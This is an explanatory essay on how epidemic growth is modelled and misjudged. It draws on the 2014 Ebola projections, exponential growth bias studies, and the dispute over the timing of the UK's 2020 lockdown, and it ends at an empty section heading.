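Steady exponential growth requires patients to keep infecting new people at the same rate. That assumption poorly describes diseases like Ebola, which spread through close contact. More than 70 percent of infections in the West African epidemic of 2014–15 may have come from family or extended family, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). Once the virus has infected most of a household, it has to reach another one to keep spreading.

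Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, describe slower growth by adding one parameter to the usual equation. If C is the total number of cases so far,

dC/dt = r · C^p

Growth is exponential when p is 1. The number of new cases a day stays constant when p is 0 and rises in a straight line when p is 0.5. For any p below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1−p).

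Suppose there have been 100 cases and the next doubling takes 20 days. The choice of p makes little difference at first and a very large one later:

| Days from now | Total cases, p = 1 | Total cases, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 400 | 340 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 1,090 |
| 200 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

Viboud and colleagues fitted the equation to the early phases of 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61. The 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco grew almost exponentially, with a p of 0.98, and a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Bangladesh came close, at 0.95. p was 0.57 for AIDS cases in New York City and about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay. Local Ebola outbreaks in West Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.97.

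The 20 outbreaks were a convenience sample, so 0.61 is not an average for all epidemics. Many of the estimates are also imprecise. In Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the West African epidemic probably began, p was 0.71, but the 95 percent range was 0.31 to 1.0, which includes exponential growth. The value of p also does not show what slowed an outbreak, because clustered contacts, differences in susceptibility, changes in behaviour and official measures can all lower it. In Guéckédou, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention, which suggests that contacts and behaviour slowed it.

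Slow local growth doesn't guarantee slow growth overall. Total Ebola cases in West Africa appeared to grow exponentially for five or six generations of infection because outbreaks kept starting in new districts. District figures that would have shown the slower local growth became public only in November 2014, after the main surge had passed.

### When people respond to the danger

People who learn that a disease is spreading may stay at home, wear masks or change how they bury the dead, and governments may close schools. A simple model shows how this pulls R towards 1. Suppose each patient would infect two people if nobody took precautions, and that precautions increase with the number of cases I in the current generation:

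R = 2 / (1 + I/1,000)

R is about 1.8 at 100 cases and falls to 1 at 1,000 cases, where the outbreak stops growing. Starting from 100 cases, the next six generations have 182, 308, 471, 640, 780 and 877 cases.

A forecaster who saw the first 100 cases and warned that they would double six times, to 6,400, would have been right about what would happen if nobody reacted, though the warning would later appear exaggerated sevenfold. The case numbers cannot show whether the warning was right, because a change of season that lowered R by the same amounts would produce the same curve.

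The outbreak continues at R = 1. In this example, 1,000 people become infected in every generation, and that number depends only on how many cases it takes to make people careful. If people respond to old figures, cases overshoot that level. When precautions depend on the count from two generations earlier, cases climb to nearly 2,000, fall to about 550 and then rise again.

Manrubia and Zanette (2021), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, found similar waves in a more detailed simulation. Each of ten million simulated people takes fewer risks as infections rise, and more after being exposed without catching the disease. These reactions lower the first peak of what would otherwise be a single wave, and depending on how quickly people regain confidence, several more waves can follow while R fluctuates around 1. The shrinking number of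 people who can still catch the disease also contributes. Manrubia and Zanette suggest that individual reactions alone could explain why R stayed near 1 in many countries after the first waves of Covid-19. The simulation shows this is possible, though government measures were changing at the same time.

Voluntary caution can also begin before any official measure. When Israel imposed its first lockdown, analysts expected a sharp bend in the infection and hospital figures but did not see one. Sanders (2025), in *coupling between risk and cautious behavior affect epidemic morbidity, mortality and dynamics*, suggests that news from Italy and China had already led people at high risk to avoid contact. This is plausible, but his model only illustrates the explanation and does not test it against others.

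This kind of response is a weak reason to ignore a warning. People become careful because they believe the danger is rising, so they will be slower to react if a low reading has reassured them.

### Ceilings that early data barely reveal

The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

dC/dt = r · C · (1 − C/K)

New cases peak when the total reaches half the ceiling. Long before then, the ceiling has almost no visible effect on growth. At 500 cases, a ceiling of 10,000 slows growth by 5 percent and a ceiling of one million slows it by 0.05 percent. Ordinary variation in reporting would hide either slowdown, so the same early counts fit both ceilings. Early variant CJD cases similarly fitted both a small epidemic and a huge one.

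*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's 2015–16 Zika epidemic stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

A curve that fits well can also make a forecaster too confident. In autumn 2014, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, fitted a logistic curve to Ebola cases in Liberia and estimated a ceiling of around 5,000 reported cases, with a 95 percent range of 4,574 to 5,445. By 27 December the country had reported 8,012, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Chowell and colleagues were right that growth was slowing, when much gloomier forecasts were circulating. But their range assumed that the logistic curve was right, so it covered only uncertainty about where that curve's ceiling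 lay.

The confinement model that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain's Covid-19 cases shows why a turning point is so hard to forecast. In the long run, R falls to

R₀ · leaving rate / (entering rate + leaving rate)

where R₀ is its value before confinement. The epidemic turns only if this is below 1, though growth slows at first in either case.

Castro and colleagues made their fit 18 days into Spain's confinement. With its middle values, 6.2 percent of people enter confinement each day and 0.7 percent leave, which gives a long-run R of about 2. If only 0.3 percent left each day, R would fall to 0.93 and the epidemic would eventually shrink. By their equation, the number of active cases in the two scenarios differs by just 6 percent after 18 days of confinement but about eightfold after 120 days, when one epidemic is growing and the other is shrinking. Analysts on day 18 would have had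 to detect that 6 percent difference in uncertain case counts.

Even with data from up to three weeks after the peak, the model's predicted dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months. More data did not always narrow the forecasts. Castro and colleagues conclude that modellers can state with confidence only the probabilities of different outcomes. This limit applies to predictions of decline as well as disaster.

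### The CDC's 2014 Ebola projection

The best-known overestimate of the West African Ebola epidemic is the CDC's *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published in September 2014 by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. When it was published, the two countries had reported 4,835 cases, according to KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola*. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths.

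In the model, each patient was infectious for six days and in that time infected an average of 0.12 people if in hospital, 0.18 if at home with precautions and safe burial, and 1.8 if at home without them. In Liberia about 10 percent of patients were in hospital and 8 percent were at home with precautions, which makes R, the average across all patients, about 1.5. If 25 percent were in hospital and 45 percent at home with precautions, R would fall to about 0.65. This explains why Meltzer and colleagues could project, for the same date in January, either an enormous epidemic or one that was almost over.

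They made the large figure conditional on no additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, and wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out their announced measures. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that in November the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, told a US Senate hearing he did not expect the projections to come true. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the improvement to new treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour, including safer burials.

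As a conditional scenario, then, the projection was not refuted by the final count. Comparing 1.4 million with 28,610 is also unfair, since only the first number includes unreported cases. The CDC's own later check compares reported cases with the uncorrected projection for the same date:

| Country | Projected total by 27 December 2014 | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
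| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection for Liberia was 28 times too high, while the one for Sierra Leone was too low, even though interventions had increased there too. Small differences in the early growth rate caused most of this difference. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone, and the model extrapolated both rates for months.

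Interventions cannot explain the whole error in Liberia. New cases there peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, before the CDC published the projection. Chowell and colleagues noted in 2014 that the slowdown had begun before the larger international response, probably because people were keeping their distance, isolating patients and changing how they held funerals. The projection's condition that behaviour would stay the same was therefore already false when the CDC published it.

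Even the CDC's scenarios with interventions were too pessimistic. In one, the share of patients in treatment units rose from 10 percent in September to 70 percent by late December, and new cases still peaked at 1,335 a day in the two countries combined. Actual cases peaked at about 600 a week in Liberia and 750 a week in Sierra Leone, which would total fewer than 200 a day even if the peaks had coincided. Other groups made similar errors. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites a model that projected 40,000 cases in a single Liberian county in its best case, which assumed much stronger control measures.

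In a 2017 review, Chowell and colleagues attribute such overestimates partly to models that ignored clustered transmission and people's reactions to the epidemic. Modellers could have allowed for changing behaviour at the time, since *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a 2014 model in which hospitalisation and safe burial varied over time.

The projection did much better over short periods. About two weeks after the last data used to fit the model, it projected 2,618 cases for Liberia, where 2,407 were reported, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone, where 1,620 were reported. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate, but they extended theirs to nearly five. Chowell and colleagues would treat any early forecast more than a few weeks ahead as a scenario.

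They also think the dire estimates probably helped bring about the strong international response. If so, the projection helped prevent the outcome it predicted, though this is more plausible for Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in mid-November, than for Liberia.

### When the ceiling is too high to help

The West African Ebola epidemic stopped while the vast majority of people could still catch the virus. The ceiling on cases depended largely on how people behaved and how well health workers isolated patients, so it could have risen if either had changed. Even with that ceiling, more than 11,000 people died.

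Whether a ceiling is reassuring depends on where it lies relative to the level that causes serious harm. In March 2020, steady doubling would have filled London's 800 intensive care beds in 15 days. If growth had instead followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 patients, the beds would have filled only about half a day later. With a ceiling of 1,600, twice the number of beds, they would have filled four and a half days later than under steady doubling. The ceiling would have had to be 800 or lower to keep every patient in an existing bed.

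## How people misjudge growth

People who judge growth by intuition usually underestimate it. They expect a quantity that keeps doubling to rise more like a straight line, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Someone with this bias may know that a low number is growing and still expect it to stay fairly low. Forecasters who project an epidemic's growth months ahead can make the opposite error and predict far too many cases, as the CDC did for Liberia in 2014.

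### The 1975 experiment and its critic

The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiment on how people misjudge growth in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

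Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the experiment "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. One flaw is that Wagenaar and Sagaria give the correct answer as 25,000, but each value in the series is about 2.718 times the one before, which leads to 22,026. Correcting this hardly changes the result. The cut-off for "less than half" falls from 12,500 to 11,013 and the cut-off for "less than a tenth" from 2,500 to 2,203, so only answers between the old and new cut-offs would change category. Later researchers provide stronger evidence for the bias, having found it with different tasks and different people.

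Wagenaar's group described people's forecasts with a formula. If a quantity starts at X₀ and doubles every T days, people expect that after t days it will be

α · X₀ · 2^(βt/T)

A perfect forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that α was about 1 in the earlier experiments and β was typically below 0.2. When α is 1, β is the share of the actual doublings that people expect. The health department in the earlier example sees 100 cases a day now and will face about 1,130 a day when its measures start to work. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect about 160.

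In the 1978 paper, showing people more of the series did not improve their forecasts. People made much smaller errors in Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, where they saw falling numbers instead of rising ones. For example, a growing population can be shown as a shrinking amount of land per person. With falling numbers, the best quarter of participants forecast correctly.

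People see some acceleration in growth, but too little, so it is an exaggeration to say that they think growth is linear. This holds under both Wagenaar's formula and the polynomial that Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued is a better fit for people's forecasts of rising prices. The polynomial curve bends upwards but eventually falls far behind an exponential one.

### Predicting Covid-19 cases

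*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports a March 2020 test of the bias using real epidemic data. The researchers recruited 334 people from 43 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants saw three weekly totals of Covid-19 cases from an unnamed country (Germany, the United States, France or Spain) and predicted the totals for weeks four and five. Accurate predictions could earn a small bonus.

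| Part of the outbreak | Week predicted | Actual cases (average of four countries) | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early | 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later | 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later | 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

Banerjee and colleagues put the median error for week four at 42 percent. They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, so the median participant expected 42 percent fewer doublings than occurred. That corresponds to a β of about 0.58, much better than in the 1970s experiments.

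Some of this error may not come from misunderstanding growth. Three weekly totals do not determine the next two, and a participant who reasonably expected restrictions to slow the spread would have looked biased when the restrictions did not slow it in time. Wider testing also raised the counts in ways nobody could have predicted from the earlier figures.

Asking about the past avoids this problem. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked American participants on Mechanical Turk to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7 percent, because their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more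 than liberals did.

The bias is common but not universal. In an experiment by Ryan and Evers (2021), 77 percent of participants' predictions of future case counts were too low and 23 percent were too high.

### Doubling times and time gained

The size of the error depends heavily on how the growth is described. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 infections. Without countermeasures, infections would grow by 26 percent a day, doubling every three days. With measures such as distancing, they would grow by 9 percent a day, doubling every eight days. Students saw either the percentages or the doubling times, and estimated either the number of infections after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million. They were not supposed to use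 a calculator.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given percentages | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections after 30 days with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Infections avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million without measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
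| Days to a million with measures | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by the measures | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Going from 974 to a million takes ten doublings. The median student who saw percentages expected about four, and the median student who saw doubling times expected about eight. The share who underestimated the spread fell from 90 to 67 percent.

Students did much better on questions about time. Only 36 percent underestimated the benefit of the measures when they saw doubling times and estimated the days gained, compared with 94 percent when they saw percentages and estimated the infections avoided. The arithmetic is easier, since a student who realises that a million is ten doublings away can multiply ten by three days and by eight days. The first answer is 30 days, and it may have helped that a month is a natural guess.

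Students made their worst errors when estimating how many infections the measures would prevent. The median student who saw percentages estimated 8,600, less than 1 percent of the true figure. Even students who underestimated growth could have given an answer consistent with their own forecasts by subtracting the infections they expected with the measures from those they expected without them. But among students who estimated the infections avoided before making those forecasts, 66 percent of those given percentages and 76 percent of those given doubling times gave a number smaller than the difference between their forecasts. People may therefore undervalue early action by more than their error about growth would suggest.

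Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Among those who estimated infections, 83 percent of the group given percentages and 91 percent of the group given doubling times thought most other participants' answers were too low. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were overconfident about questions involving exponential growth, even when they could use a spreadsheet, and people who overrate their ability have little reason to ask for help.

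Graphs may not help people judge growth much better. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, participants who saw weekly totals as numbers made smaller errors than those who saw the same totals as a graph.

### From estimates to attitudes and behaviour

These experiments show that people make poor estimates. In late March 2020, Lammers and colleagues ran two more studies with American Mechanical Turk participants to test whether better estimates change attitudes.

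In the first experiment, half the participants received a warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, along with the fact that US cases were doubling every three days. This group estimated recent growth more accurately and expressed more support for social distancing. However, only this group was told the doubling time, so its members may have become more supportive because they learned how fast the virus was spreading, whether or not they had previously misunderstood exponential growth.

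The next study addressed this by telling everyone the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. One group directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later, while the other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's, and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more. This is better evidence that understanding growth affects attitudes. The size of the effect is still unclear because Lammers and colleagues report that the differences in support were statistically significant (P = 0.019 and P = 0.024) but not how large they were.

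Schonger and Sele note that teaching has had mixed results in other experiments, partly reducing the bias in some and having almost no effect in others. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German research note, reports that an educational exercise reduced the bias and increased consent to distancing measures, which agrees with the American result.

People can also support precautions without understanding growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports that 39 percent of the German students surveyed strongly underestimated exponential growth. Yet when the students judged three imaginary cases of people breaking distancing rules, 80, 49 and 84 percent called the behaviour unacceptable. They may have been following official advice or the views of people around them.

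The evidence about behaviour in the pandemic is weaker still. Banerjee and colleagues combined participants' reports of how often they took precautions, such as washing their hands and wearing masks, into an index of compliance. They describe compliance as markedly lower among people with a larger bias, but in their regressions the average prediction error accounts for only 0.7 percent of the variation in the index, and the link is at best marginally significant. A larger error was more clearly associated with tolerance of other people's rule-breaking, although it explained only about 2 percent of the variation. All of these measures are self-reported, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that the bias caused any of the differences.

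There is better evidence about financial decisions. Schonger and Sele cite experimental work showing that misjudging compound growth affects how people save for retirement. This makes a similar effect on health precautions plausible. However, people in an epidemic face an uncertain growth rate and strong social pressure, while savers usually act alone and know the interest rate.

The finding that people underestimate growth is therefore well replicated, at least among students and paid online volunteers, who do not represent the general population. The evidence for describing measures by the time they gain is much weaker. It comes from one experiment, and a later article by Schonger and Sele (2021) reanalyses part of the same data, so that article is not an independent test. The experiment also did not ask whether the students would support the measures. They might understand a fifty-day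 delay more easily than 985,000 avoided infections and still find it less persuasive.

### Underestimating growth is different from underestimating danger

People who underestimate growth do not necessarily underestimate the growing danger. One reason is that they can overestimate its current level. Lammers and colleagues' participants overestimated the number of cases on 17 March. If the virus had stopped spreading that day, they would have overestimated the size of the epidemic.

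The conclusion also fails when growth does not last. In mid-September 2014, Liberia had reported about 2,400 Ebola cases and was finding about 600 more a week. A person with extreme exponential growth bias might have assumed that the weekly number would stay at 600 and predicted about 11,400 cases by 27 December. That prediction would have been about 40 percent higher than the number Liberia reported, a far smaller error than the CDC's.

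Covid-19 in the United States is a less extreme example. Recorded cases reached about 200,000 at the end of March 2020. Anyone who applied the three-day doubling time correctly for another 15 days would have forecast 6.4 million by mid-April, but the recorded total was still below 700,000. Higher estimates like those Lammers and colleagues elicited show a better grasp of the mathematics but can still be worse forecasts.

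Other biases can make people exaggerate a danger. In a Bloomberg column of 28 February 2020, *The Cognitive Bias That Makes Us Panic About Coronavirus*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that probability neglect was having this effect with Covid-19. When an outcome is vivid and frightening, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how unlikely it is. Sunstein accepted that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but he thought that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be, and that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the virus.

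That advice was soon out of date. Banerjee and colleagues report that Italy had 1,689 confirmed cases on 2 March and 21,157 on 15 March. Confirmed cases in the United States rose from a few dozen to about 200,000 during March, although increased testing explains part of the rise. By 26 March, Sunstein was arguing in another Bloomberg column that the costs and benefits favoured strict precautions.

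Sunstein may well have been right that most of his readers were unlikely to catch the virus that week. Probability neglect is real, and someone who cancelled a trip in February because of a frightening news report could have been showing it. But his readers also needed to know their chances over the following months, and with cases doubling every few days, a low chance of infection in February was a poor guide to those. The same person could have overestimated the risk that week and underestimated the risk a month later.

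## How epidemic models are used to argue for early action

In March 2020 many people called for strict measures against Covid-19 while their countries' case counts were still small. *Coronavirus* (Pueyo, 2020) reached perhaps the largest audience, with more than 28 million views in a week. Tomas Pueyo, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, pointed out that when Chinese authorities closed Wuhan on 23 January, doctors were diagnosing about 400 new cases a day, but about 2,500 people a day were falling ill. When he wrote, several Western countries had already passed that number of diagnoses, and he urged their leaders to act the same day.

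The argument has five premises:

- the outbreak could plausibly grow;
- total harm rises with the size the outbreak reaches before anyone acts;
- the proposed measures would slow it;
- delay is costly compared with a false alarm;
- if the outbreak fades, people can lift the measures without lasting damage.

A low case count is compatible with all five but doesn't establish any of them. Even growth is hard to judge early on, because many small outbreaks die out by chance. Hot Air's *How the world can avoid screwing up the response to COVID-19 again* quotes Paul Biddinger, an emergency preparedness expert at Harvard, warning that "if you wait for big numbers, it will be too late." The article recommends taking small numbers very seriously, which doesn't have to mean locking down a city.

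### What the standard model supplies

The premises about size and about measures come from the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, the simplest standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious, and the rest, who have recovered or died. If infectious people pass on the infection at rate β and stop being infectious at rate γ, then

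dI/dt = β·I·S/N − γ·I

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1, infections grow at the rate β − γ, and R is β/γ.

Suppose patients are infectious for five days on average and each infects two others, so that γ is 0.2 and β is 0.4. Infections then grow fourfold a week. By the time 1,000 people are infectious, about 2,000 have caught the disease. If measures at that point cut β to 0.1, R falls to 0.5, and the 1,000 infectious people start chains that add another 1,000 infections before the outbreak dies out, bringing the total to about 3,000. If the same measures start a week later, the total is about four times as large, or 12,000.

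*Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, gives the general rule that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths, as long as R is constant at the start.

This rule assumes the measures stay in place until the outbreak ends. If people lift them while nearly everyone is still susceptible, growth resumes, and much of the benefit of starting early may only be delay. With R at 2 and no measures, about 80 percent of the population eventually catches the disease, whether the outbreak started with ten cases or a thousand.

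The assumption that control measures work is less certain than it appears in the equations. In the model, anything that lowers the transmission rate, β, slows the epidemic by definition. But whether closing schools lowers β, and by how much, depends on how people behave, which researchers have to learn from data.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Suppose officials see a small outbreak that has a probability p of taking off. A measure against it costs C. An outbreak that takes off will cause harm L if the measure starts now and 4L if it starts in a week. By the end of that week, everyone will know whether the outbreak is growing.

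Acting now costs C + pL on average. Waiting costs p(C + 4L), because officials then pay for the measure only if they need it. Acting now is better when

(1 − p)C < 3pL

The left side is the expected waste from a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra harm from delay. If p is 20 percent, acting now is better when C is below 0.75L. For example, if L were equivalent to £4 billion, a measure costing less than £3 billion would be worth taking at once, even though it would prove unnecessary four times out of five.

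The verdict is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Act now if C is below |
|---|---|
| None (p = 20%) | 0.75L |
| p is 5% | 0.16L |
| p is 1% | 0.03L |
| The measure has only a one in three chance of working | 0.25L |
| The measure does lasting damage worth another 4C | 0.15L |
| Officials can cancel after a week, having spent a tenth of C | 7.5L |
| It takes two weeks to learn whether the outbreak is growing | 3.75L |

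A weak measure lowers the limit because, when the measure fails, the harm is the same whether officials start it early or late. Lasting damage lowers the limit because officials cannot undo a mistake. All the rows assume that the measure would be worth using in a confirmed epidemic, which might not be true of a very weak or very damaging measure.

People who ask for more data before acting often overlook the case in the last row. If evidence comes slowly and the outbreak keeps growing at the same rate, waiting does more harm. In this calculation, waiting is useful only if the officials might learn something that changes their decision.

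However, the formula does not estimate p, the chance of take-off. If that chance is 1 percent, even a fourfold rise in harm justifies only a minor precaution. Uncertainty about the growth rate can raise the expected harm from delay above the best guess, but it does not make take-off more likely.

### What a day or a week cost in 2020

The best-known estimate for a single day is from Britta Jewell, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, who said that acting one day earlier could reduce cases by 40 percent. She gave the figure in an interview published in the New York Times in March 2020 and reprinted in Pulse Uganda's *The Exponential Power of Now*. But her own example in the interview uses growth of 30 percent a day. At that rate, acting a day earlier leaves 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the cases, a reduction of 23 percent.

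The 40 percent came from someone else's graph, apparently Pueyo's. Pueyo wrote that in a model loosely resembling Hubei, the province around Wuhan, waiting one more day creates 40 percent more cases. Acting a day sooner would then mean 29 percent fewer cases, so Jewell seems to have turned an increase into a reduction of the same size. Pueyo's figure is also high, since elsewhere in the essay he uses a doubling time of 6.2 days, at which a day's delay adds about 12 percent.

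Jewell also estimated that, after a month of steady growth, preventing one infection today would have averted about 2,400 infections, while preventing one a week later would have averted about 600. This fourfold difference is too small for her assumption of 30 percent daily growth, which produces a 6.3-fold rise in seven days. She cautioned that someone who avoids infection may still catch the virus a few weeks later. By then more of that person's contacts may be immune, so the infection may spread less far.

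Estimates for whole countries use more elaborate models. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, used reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how transmission had changed in US counties. They then simulated the epidemic again with the changes starting earlier. According to Michigan Public (2020), the first version of their analysis, in May 2020, found that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths. A summary, Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), gives reductions of 62 percent in reported infections and 55 percent in reported deaths, with 95 percent ranges of 55 to 68 and 46 to 62. (It describes the shift as one to two weeks, but 36,000 is 55 percent of about 65,000,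 roughly the US death toll in early May, so the percentages appear to be for one week.)

Reviewers for the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium objected that *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* lumped all measures together, so officials could not use it to decide which measure to bring forward. They also thought the results applied mainly to densely populated cities.

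*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated 48,600 deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020. Its model gave 25,600 deaths (95 percent range 15,900 to 38,400) if lockdown had started a week earlier and 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) if it had started a week later. Another model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gave 34,000 fewer deaths and 74 percent fewer confirmed cases by 1 June if measures had started a week earlier, and 93 percent fewer cases if they had started two weeks earlier. The two reductions in cases are almost exactly what steady growth with a doubling time of 3.6 days would produce.

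Shorter shifts in the timing of measures also had large effects in models of other countries. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites a model by Yang and colleagues in which the epidemic would have reached about 41,000 cases by the end of April if measures had come five days earlier, and about 352,000 if they had come five days later. The review also cites a model of Germany, from *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, in which a five-day shift changed total cases at least threefold. That model represents each intervention as a change in the rate at which the virus spreads.

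| Estimate | Outcome | Implied rise per week of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, a week earlier | Deaths, England | 1.9-fold |
| Knock and colleagues, a week later | Deaths, England | 2.7-fold |
| Pei and colleagues | Reported deaths, US | 2.2-fold |
| Pei and colleagues | Reported infections, US | 2.6-fold |
| *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* | Confirmed cases, England | 3.8-fold |
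| Yang and colleagues | Cases | 4.5-fold |

All of these models imply that a week's difference in timing mattered a great deal, though in most the effect is smaller than the fourfold rise in the decision example. Their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate measurements would be, because in every model transmission falls when measures begin and harm then scales with the number already infected.

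*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* also found that imposing measures a week earlier would have cut the time needed under full lockdown from 69 days to 35. If early action halves the cost of the measure as well as reducing the harm, the condition for acting now becomes (1 − 2p)C < 3pL, where C is the cost of the shorter lockdown. At p = 20 percent, the limit on C rises from 0.75L to L. Once p reaches 50 percent, acting now is better whatever the lockdown costs, provided it would be worth imposing later.

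### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* used a figure of 23,000 fewer deaths to support its conclusion that the government should have imposed the lockdown of 23 March 2020 a week earlier. The figure, which was debated publicly in November 2025, comes from an estimate by Knock and colleagues. The model's full range is roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths.

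The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the Inquiry presented the 23,000 figure. Its letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modelling had "established" the reduction. Neil Ferguson, whose group at Imperial College London produced the estimate, had confirmed to the regulator that the simulation brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated effect of starting voluntary distancing on about 9 March and locking down on about 16 March, not just of changing the lockdown date.

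In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied that "established" had been too definitive. He maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, not on one model. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a harsher criticism from the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

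The most detailed technical challenge came earlier, when Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model that Knock and colleagues had used. The original let the transmission rate change direction only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or measures, with straight lines between them. Wood and Wit replaced these lines with a smooth curve that could bend at any time to fit the data, and corrected some assumed delays. With these changes, the model indicated that R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown began. Wood and Wit concluded there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates.

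*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* reached a similar result by back-calculation from deaths. English hospital deaths peaked by 10 April, and the typical delay from infection to death was about 23 days, which suggests that infections peaked around 18 March. But delays vary so widely that subtracting the typical delay cannot reliably date the peak to within a few days. The study used the whole distribution of delays, and its result also depends on how smoothly the researchers assumed infections rose and fell.

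Wood, Wit and colleagues add a simpler objection in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2025) to the popular argument that lockdowns worked because cases fell after they began. Governments lock down only when cases are rising, and every wave eventually falls, so cases would fall after a lockdown even if it did nothing. They also complain that nobody had tested how well the models predicted the effects of measures. For example, an Imperial College model projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths under a policy like Sweden's, but about 6,000 occurred.

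If Wood and Wit are right, it is much less clear that a compulsory lockdown was necessary, but the argument for early action still holds. They disagree with Knock and colleagues mainly about which measures reduced transmission in mid-March, and suggest that the milder ones were more effective than that team had thought. Starting those measures a week earlier could still have saved thousands of lives. The Inquiry also says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

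The figure of 23,000 deaths also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also started earlier. They estimated that R was 0.88 during the November lockdown and would have been 1.05 if nobody had gained immunity in the first wave. With less immunity, the same restrictions might not have stopped infections from rising, so some of the 23,000 deaths might only have been postponed. Postponement would still have had value, because doctors learned to treat patients better and vaccination began in December.

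### Whether governments can take it back

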